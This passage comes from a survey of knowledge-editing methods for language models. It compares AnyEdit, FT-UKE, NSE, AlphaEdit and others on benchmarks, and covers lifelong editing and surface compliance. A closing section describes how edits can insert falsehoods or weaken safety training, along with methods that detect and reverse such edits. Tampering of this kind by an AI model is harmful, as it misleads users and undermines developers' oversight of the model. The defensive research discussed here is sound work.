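$$\Delta W_{\text{out}} = -\gamma\sum_t g_t k_t^T$$

where $\gamma$ is the learning rate, $k_t$ is the key at token $t$, and $g_t$ is the gradient of the loss with respect to the matrix's output there. With the loss on all target tokens, each of them helps to set the change, as if every token were an anchor. With the loss on one token, nothing trains the model to produce the rest of the text. Fine-tuning of this kind therefore avoids the efficacy barrier without searching for any vectors. But it has no counterpart to MEMIT's $C_0$, so nothing in the formula explicitly protects old facts.

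The "AnyEdit" in this retest is AnyEdit*, the stronger version. ROUGE-L on Llama3-8B-Instruct came out as follows:

| Test set | Method | Original question | Reworded question | Locality | Average |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| UnKEBench-Loc | AnyEdit* | 99.48 | 77.62 | 60.24 | 79.11 |
| UnKEBench-Loc | FT-UKE | 99.97 | 97.07 | 50.04 | 82.36 |
| AKEW-Loc | AnyEdit* | 99.99 | 43.33 | 43.33 | 62.22 |
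| AKEW-Loc | FT-UKE | 99.99 | 65.51 | 48.52 | 71.34 |

FT-UKE wins on both averages, almost entirely because of the reworded questions. It is clearly better on AKEW-Loc, where it also has better locality. On UnKEBench-Loc, AnyEdit* disturbs other answers less, so the ranking depends on how much weight locality gets. If locality counted twice, AnyEdit* would score 74.4 and FT-UKE 74.3. The average is a crude measure, since the unedited model scores 49.1 on UnKEBench-Loc, above MEMIT's 39.6, only because it is unchanged.

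On reworded UnKEBench questions with Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct, the retest scores were much lower than the original ones. Jiang and colleagues published a score of 82.6 for AnyEdit*, while Xiong and colleagues measured 51.3. UnKE's score also fell, from 67.0 to 51.3. The scores on the original questions were close, at 98.8 and 97.0 for AnyEdit*. Xiong and colleagues say they followed AnyEdit's configuration, but they do not explain the difference. FT-UKE scored 97.0 on the same reworded questions, so it did better than AnyEdit* whichever of the two AnyEdit* scores is used.

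Editing many texts into the model at once widened FT-UKE's lead. With batches of 50 AKEW texts, FT-UKE averaged 62.2, UnKE 54.4 and AnyEdit* 39.2. AnyEdit* had been ahead of UnKE with single texts and batches of 10. On the original questions alone, AnyEdit* fell from 99.8 at batches of 10 to 48.8 at 50, while UnKE stayed at 97.9. This is probably because AnyEdit* stores several anchors per text where UnKE stores one, so the same layer must learn far more new states, but Xiong and colleagues did not test this explanation.

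The gap is even wider on EditEverything, though the results there measure only how well the edited model reproduces the target. On Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct, Tian and colleagues measured 99.90 BLEU for FT-UKE, compared with 72.64 for AnyEdit and 75.00 for AnyEdit++, both with MEMIT's update. On poetry, FT-UKE scored 100.00 and AnyEdit scored 49.07. These results don't cover locality or reworded questions, so they don't show how achieving near-perfect recall with FT-UKE affected the rest of the model.

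### Facts that depend on their context

A model can recite a passage and still fail to use the facts in it. Reworded questions hardly test this, because they still ask for the whole text. When the model produces the fifth fact, for example, it already has the first four in its context.

Zhou and colleagues fine-tuned Llama3-8B and Qwen2.5-7B on AKEW texts, then asked directly about single facts in the order they appeared. ROUGE scores fell by up to 56.0% between the first facts and the last. According to one text, the actress Blanchette Brunoy began her career in the 1930s, but the fine-tuned model's answer was the 1990s.

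They call the problem Context Reliance. The model learns a fact together with the text before it, and fails to recall the fact when that text is missing. To check this, they put the earlier text back in front of the question, making sure it did not contain the answer. The probability of the right answer almost recovered. This is good evidence that training had stored many of the facts in some form and that the question alone was not enough to retrieve them.

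Zhou and colleagues also offer a proof for a very simplified transformer after one training step. Suppose the model attends to one relevant word and one context word, with $\rho$ times as much attention on the context word. Up to negligible terms, the scores of the new and old answers are then:

| Words present | New answer | Old answer |
|---|---|---|
| Both | $\gamma$ | $1/(1+\rho^2)$ |
| Relevant word only | $\gamma/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ | $1/\sqrt{1+\rho^2}$ |

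With equal attention ($\rho = 1$) and a learning rate $\gamma$ of 0.8, the new answer scores higher than the old one, 0.80 to 0.50, when both words are present. Without the context word, it scores lower, 0.57 to 0.71. But the theorem assumes that $\gamma$ is below 1. At 1.2, the same formulas give the new answer the higher score even without the context word, 0.85 to 0.71. So the proof shows that Context Reliance can arise from gradient descent, but not that it is an "inherent consequence" of it, as Zhou and colleagues claim. Their experiments are more persuasive on this point, because accuracy still fell for later facts with 10, 20 or 30 training steps.

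Two simple remedies did not work. Training on separate sentences helped later facts slightly but hurt early ones, perhaps because words like "he" lost their referents, and training on paraphrases made recall worse throughout. Zhou and colleagues' own method, COIN, adds two terms to the usual next-token loss:

$$L = L_{\text{next}} + \alpha\,\mathrm{KL}\big(P(\cdot \mid \text{all earlier text})\,\|\,P(\cdot \mid \text{last } k \text{ tokens})\big) + \beta\,\|(W - W_0)C_0\|^2$$

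The KL term measures how much the model's prediction changes when the model is given only the last $k$ tokens, with $k$ set to 5 for instruction-tuned models. Reducing this term pushes the model to predict each fact from nearby words. The last term protects old facts using the same $C_0$ as MEMIT. COIN cut the decline in ROUGE between the first and last facts from 41.8% to 22.9%, but it required extra computation.

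Context Reliance is a good reason not to judge fine-tuning by recitation, but AnyEdit still did worse than fine-tuning on UnKEBench's single-fact questions. In Zhou and colleagues' tests, Llama3-8B-Instruct scored 17.5 for ROUGE-L without editing, 13.6 after AnyEdit, 36.0 after plain fine-tuning and 44.5 after COIN. Jiang and colleagues reported a much higher score for AnyEdit, 41.7. The prompts may explain some of the gap, since Zhou and colleagues set aside five entries as worked examples for the prompt, and an edit tied to one question could be sensitive to text placed before it.

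Zhou and colleagues did not test FT-UKE either. They fine-tuned on the raw text with no question, whereas FT-UKE, like AnyEdit, learns the text as the answer to a particular question. They suspect that AnyEdit did badly because it ties new knowledge to that question. FT-UKE could have the same weakness, and Xiong and colleagues would not have detected it, because they never asked about single facts from the edited texts.

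## Editing as a way to correct and control a model

The basic reason to edit a model is to correct a wrong or outdated answer without the cost of retraining. In AnyEdit's introduction, Jiang and colleagues add that fine-tuning risks overfitting. In their impact statement, they expect editing at scale to make models more responsive to changes in the world.

NUS Computing's feature on AlphaEdit, *Up-to-date AI Without the Side Effects* (2025), makes a bigger case for editing. AlphaEdit, which won an Outstanding Paper Award at ICLR 2025, confines changes to directions that leave stored facts alone. The feature describes medical assistants that could learn about a new drug interaction without losing older guidance, and legal assistants that could learn about a new ruling without losing precedents. It compares this to editing a digital encyclopedia one entry at a time. It also suggests that AlphaEdit's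 approach could help align models with human values or make them safer.

The feature offers no experiment to support that last suggestion, and editing values is a big step from editing facts. Someone can write and check an edit to a fact because the question and answer are known, whereas a value has to hold for questions nobody has thought of yet. Even for facts, the encyclopedia comparison assumes that an entry stays the same while people edit the others, that the model uses the entry when it answers, and that whoever does the editing means well.

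### Why long runs of edits fail

In *Neuron-Level Sequential Editing* (NSE), Jiang and colleagues describe two ways a series of edits can fail. The model may forget earlier edits, as when a new fact about cats undoes an earlier edit about the Olympics, or it may break down and continue a sentence with "was was was". Li, Liu and colleagues (2024) had already found in *Should We Really Edit Language Models?* that after 10,000 single edits, their models answered every input with an empty string or random characters. Most methods of that time could make only a few dozen edits before the model's general ability declined.

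NSE computes each new value on the model's original weights, because values computed on edited weights drifted further with every round. It ranks neurons by the size of their entries in the key and changes only the smallest group whose entries make up a set share of the total. After each round, it adds the new keys to $C_0$, the summary of old keys, so that later edits preserve earlier ones. It then edits again any facts that are still too far from their target state.

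Jiang and colleagues made 2,000 CounterFact edits to Llama3-8B in batches of 100. GRACE, one of the baselines, leaves the model's weights unchanged and stores its edits separately.

| Method | Edit success | Generalization | Locality |
|---|---|---|---|
| No edit | 7.9 | 10.6 | 89.5 |
| MEMIT | 65.7 | 64.7 | 51.6 |
| GRACE | 90.7 | 0.1 | 87.2 |
| NSE | 96.1 | 78.4 | 87.7 |

MEMIT's row is worse than it looks, because CounterFact only compares two answers and a model that produces noise would score about 50 in every column. On six general language tasks, NSE's scores after 3,000 edits still matched those of the unedited model, while ROME's and MEMIT's had dropped to zero after 1,000 to 2,000 edits. NSE did less well on zsRE, where edit success reached only 62.3, up from 37.0 before editing.

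The neuron selection that gives the method its name had little effect. Without it, edit success on CounterFact fell by 0.14 points and locality rose by 0.02. Computing values on the original weights mattered more. Without that step, generalization rose to 91.2 but locality fell to 76.6, which is still far better than MEMIT's 51.6. My best guess is that the remaining gap with MEMIT comes from the running record of earlier keys, which the ablation did not isolate.

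Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026), in *Rethinking Sequential Locate-Then-Edit*, give good reason to think that this record matters. They sort methods by what each new edit takes into account. MEMIT, used one edit at a time, protects only the old facts in $C_0$. AlphaEdit, like NSE, also protects the keys of earlier edits. Liu and colleagues go further and recompute the whole change each time, as if all $t$ edits so far had arrived together:

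$$\Delta_t = \Big(\sum_{i=1}^{t} r_i k_i^T\Big)\Big(C_0 + \sum_{i=1}^{t} k_i k_i^T\Big)^{-1}$$

Here $r_i$ is the gap that edit $i$ has to close, measured on the original weights. Each edit adds one term to both sums, so the editor needs only the running totals.

In a worst case, every edit has the same key, of length 1, and the same gap, and $C_0$ counts as one more such key. MEMIT then adds half a gap per edit, so 1,000 edits move the weights by 500 gaps. With earlier keys in the inverse, edit $t$ adds only $1/(t+1)$ of a gap, or about 6.5 gaps in total. The recomputed change never exceeds one gap. Liu and colleagues prove corresponding linear, logarithmic and constant bounds on the size of the weights, assuming that keys and gaps stay limited in size. That assumption fails once a model is close to collapse.

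Their experiments fit the theory. With one edit at a time on Llama3-8B-Instruct, MEMIT and AlphaEdit both failed after about 2,000 CounterFact edits. On Qwen3-8B, the recomputed version of MEMIT still had an edit success of 91.3% after 10,000 edits, down from 98.8% after 1,000, and MMLU accuracy fell only from 72.5% to 70.5%. Locality was low throughout, falling from 11.3% to 8.8%, so edits that last can still affect outputs they were not meant to change.

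Lifelong editing is harder with AnyEdit, which fills the memory faster than a method for short facts does. With chunks of 40 tokens, 2,000 answers of 100 tokens each would add 6,000 key-value pairs. Jiang and colleagues acknowledge that they did not optimize AnyEdit for lifelong editing. AnyEdit can use MEMIT's update, so the recomputed version of that update might well help, but Liu and colleagues tested it only on short facts.

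### Editing or looking it up

Keeping a model up to date could take far more edits than researchers usually test. In *Understanding the Limits of Lifelong Knowledge Editing in LLMs*, Thede, Roth and colleagues (2025) compared successive snapshots of Wikidata, a public database of facts, from February to July 2024. They turned the changes into WikiBigEdit, a set of 506,035 question-answer pairs, or about 3,350 a day. At that rate, a typical test of 2,000 edits would cover about fourteen hours of changes, though few applications need all of Wikidata.

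WikiBigEdit also has questions that combine two edited facts. If the podcast takes its name from the iPod, and Apple makes the iPod, the model should connect podcasts with Apple. Thede and colleagues found that editing methods performed poorly with updates on this scale. Retrieval, in which software looks up relevant facts and puts them in the prompt, could do better even by the editing field's standards. So could continual fine-tuning combined with merging the weights of different versions of the model. However, retrieval adds work to every question and has trouble with reasoning in several steps.

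Editors have improved since then. In *More Edits, More Stable*, Ma, Chen and colleagues (2026) made 500,000 WikiBigEdit edits to Llama-3-8B-Instruct with their method StableEdit. Edit success rose from 24.9% to 72.4%, and the model answered 66.9% of the reworded questions correctly. They attribute this to a normalization step that some earlier editors also use, including RLEdit, the method from *Reinforced Lifelong Editing for Language Models*. For each edit, the editor takes the gradient, subtracts the running average of gradients so far and rescales the result. This removes the component that all edits share, which would otherwise accumulate in the weights.

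When Ma and colleagues removed normalization from StableEdit, edit success on Mistral-7B was 39.1% after 20,000 edits. They call this a collapse, but the unedited model scored the same, so it looks more as if the edits had no effect. AlphaEdit's results in their tests were erratic. After 20,000 edits in batches of 100, it scored 86.1% on zsRE with Llama-3-8B-Instruct, 6.4% on another set of facts with the same model, and zero on both datasets with Mistral-7B. They compared StableEdit only with other editing methods and fine-tuning, so how it compares with retrieval remains an open question.

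### Whether the model holds the new answer

An edit can last and still work less well than its test score suggests. In *The Mirage of Model Editing*, Yang, Sun and colleagues (2025) collected 19,249 questions from three ordinary question-answering datasets and edited a model to correct the answers it had got wrong. They made each edit separately on a fresh copy of the model. Six editing methods averaged 38.5% on Llama-2-7B-chat, compared with about 96% typically reported in earlier tests.

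Much of the difference came from how researchers ran those tests. Under "teacher forcing", the tester supplies the correct earlier tokens of the answer, so one mistake cannot lead to another. Many tests also cut off the output at the length of the right answer. When Yang and colleagues let Llama-3-8B stop by itself, MEMIT's score fell from 88.6% to 46.1%. One edited model correctly named Wilhelm Conrad Röntgen as the first Nobel laureate in physics, then kept repeating the name. In another edited model's output, April Fools' Day ends at noon on "April 1st ends at noon on April 2nd".

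These failures make an edited model hard to use, but the first one barely counts as a failure to learn the fact. The scores behind the average also vary widely, from 61.1% for FT-M, a version of fine-tuning, to 1.2% for GRACE. AnyEdit was not among the six methods, and its long-text scores avoid the worst of these faults because they compare the target with text the model generated on its own.

Yang and colleagues then made 1,000 edits in a row. Models edited with FT-M still answered 40.5% of the edited questions correctly, averaged over three models. Yang and colleagues give 9.3% as the average for the other methods, but their table shows that this figure includes FT-M. Without it, the average is below 3%. But with FT-M, at most 20.4% of unrelated answers stayed correct on any of the models.

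Gu, Huang and colleagues (2026), in *The Model Agreed, But Didn't Learn*, asked whether an edited model that writes the new answer would also choose it over the old one. They edited 1,000 zsRE facts into Llama-3-8B-Instruct, then gave it multiple-choice questions with both answers and sometimes an "uncertain" option. They use the term "surface compliance" for writing the new answer but choosing the old one. In one example, the edited model wrote that Superman belongs to the DC Universe but chose its old answer, "New Gods".

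They also edited the same facts again, first to a false answer and then back to the original target. The last three columns show how often the model chose that round's target answer.

| Editor | Writes the new answer | Chooses it, round 1 | Round 2 | Round 3 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 18.1% | 33.7% | – | – |
| AlphaEdit | 78.0% | 79.4% | 56.6% | 56.8% |
| RLEdit | 72.5% | 41.9% | 8.4% | 27.8% |
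| UltraEdit | 58.5% | 37.3% | 8.0% | 34.2% |

AlphaEdit passes the first round easily. RLEdit and UltraEdit do not, and it is unclear whether they improved on the unedited model. Gu and colleagues write that both did worse, but the table shows both doing slightly better. In a separate check, the unedited model's average ranged from 38.4% to 51.3% depending on the order of the options and whether "uncertain" was one of them, so differences of four or eight points mean little.

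The choice is also weak evidence of what the model really believes, because picking a letter is a different task from writing an answer, and an edit may not carry over from one to the other. AlphaEdit may do well because it ties the new fact to the subject's name, which also appears in the multiple-choice question. AnyEdit's anchors are at the end of the question and inside the answer, so its edits might not carry over in the same way.

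The later rounds matter more for keeping a model up to date. When round 3 returned to the original target, AlphaEdit recovered to only 56.8%, so correcting a correction worked less well than the first edit. AlphaEdit's edits also tended to fail when the prompt contradicted them. When the prompt included a passage supporting the old answer, the edited model chose the new one only 5.9% of the time, compared with 14.0% for the unedited model. An edited model that retrieves an outdated document could easily go back to the outdated answer.

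The same experiment gives good reason to use retrieval. When given a passage that supported the right answer, the unedited model chose that answer 88.5% of the time, more often than the model edited with AlphaEdit did without a passage. But Gu and colleagues had these passages written to fit the answers, and a real search would not always find one as helpful.

### Edits made to mislead

Editing methods can insert false statements as well as true ones. A high score on the false statements of CounterFact or UnKEBench means a method is good at making a model repeat falsehoods. In AnyEdit, Houcheng Jiang and colleagues warn of "unauthorized knowledge injection or model tampering" and call for careful deployment and oversight. The ethics statement for NSE includes a request that researchers perform strict validation. Neither statement includes a technical safeguard. Jiang and a different group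 of colleagues, which did not include Chua, later showed that edits can undermine a model's safety training.

Ordinary edits may weaken safety too. Li and colleagues saw lower scores on two safety benchmarks after only dozens of edits. The evidence is fairly weak, because the benchmarks test whether a model can recognize toxic text and pick out true answers, not whether it refuses harmful requests, and because scores rose again at 100 edits with many of the methods.

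A developer who has kept the original weights can undo an edit by restoring them. Someone who downloads a model usually can't, and first has to find out whether anyone has edited it. *Selective Knowledge Edit Reversal via Gated Singular Vector Shrinkage* (Jiang, Chen and colleagues, 2026) summarizes the work on detection. (The first author is Weifeng Jiang, not the Houcheng Jiang of AnyEdit.) One method, DEED, uses only the edited model to classify a given fact as edited or unedited. Youssef and colleagues went further and recovered the edited relation and the new answer from the model itself.

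Youssef and colleagues also found a way to remove edits. Any weight matrix can be written as a sum of simple components, ordered by strength, and locate-then-edit methods concentrate their changes in the strongest ones. Deleting those components moves the model back toward its original answers but removes useful edits along with harmful ones.

Weifeng Jiang's team tries to remove only selected edits. Their method splits the edited matrix into its $r$ strongest components and a remainder, $W_{\text{res}}$, which it leaves alone:

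$$W_{\text{rev}} = W_{\text{res}} + \tilde U_r\,\Sigma_r\,\tilde V_r^T$$

$\Sigma_r$ holds the strengths of the components, and $\tilde U_r$ and $\tilde V_r$ hold their directions, with each entry multiplied by a number between 0 and 1. Training adjusts these numbers until the model answers the selected questions much as it would with the strong components deleted. A penalty discourages changes at every prompt token except the last one in the subject's name.

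In a test with ROME on GPT2-XL, deleting the strong components preserved only 21% of the answers that were supposed to stay. The selective method preserved 74%, though a baseline that re-edited the selected facts preserved 85%. The selective method also requires a list of the facts to reverse, so it depends on detection, and the team expects edits to be separable only when there are not too many. The method's penalty suits edits to short facts, which act at the subject's name. AnyEdit's anchors are mostly elsewhere, so reversing one of its long edits would require a different penalty.
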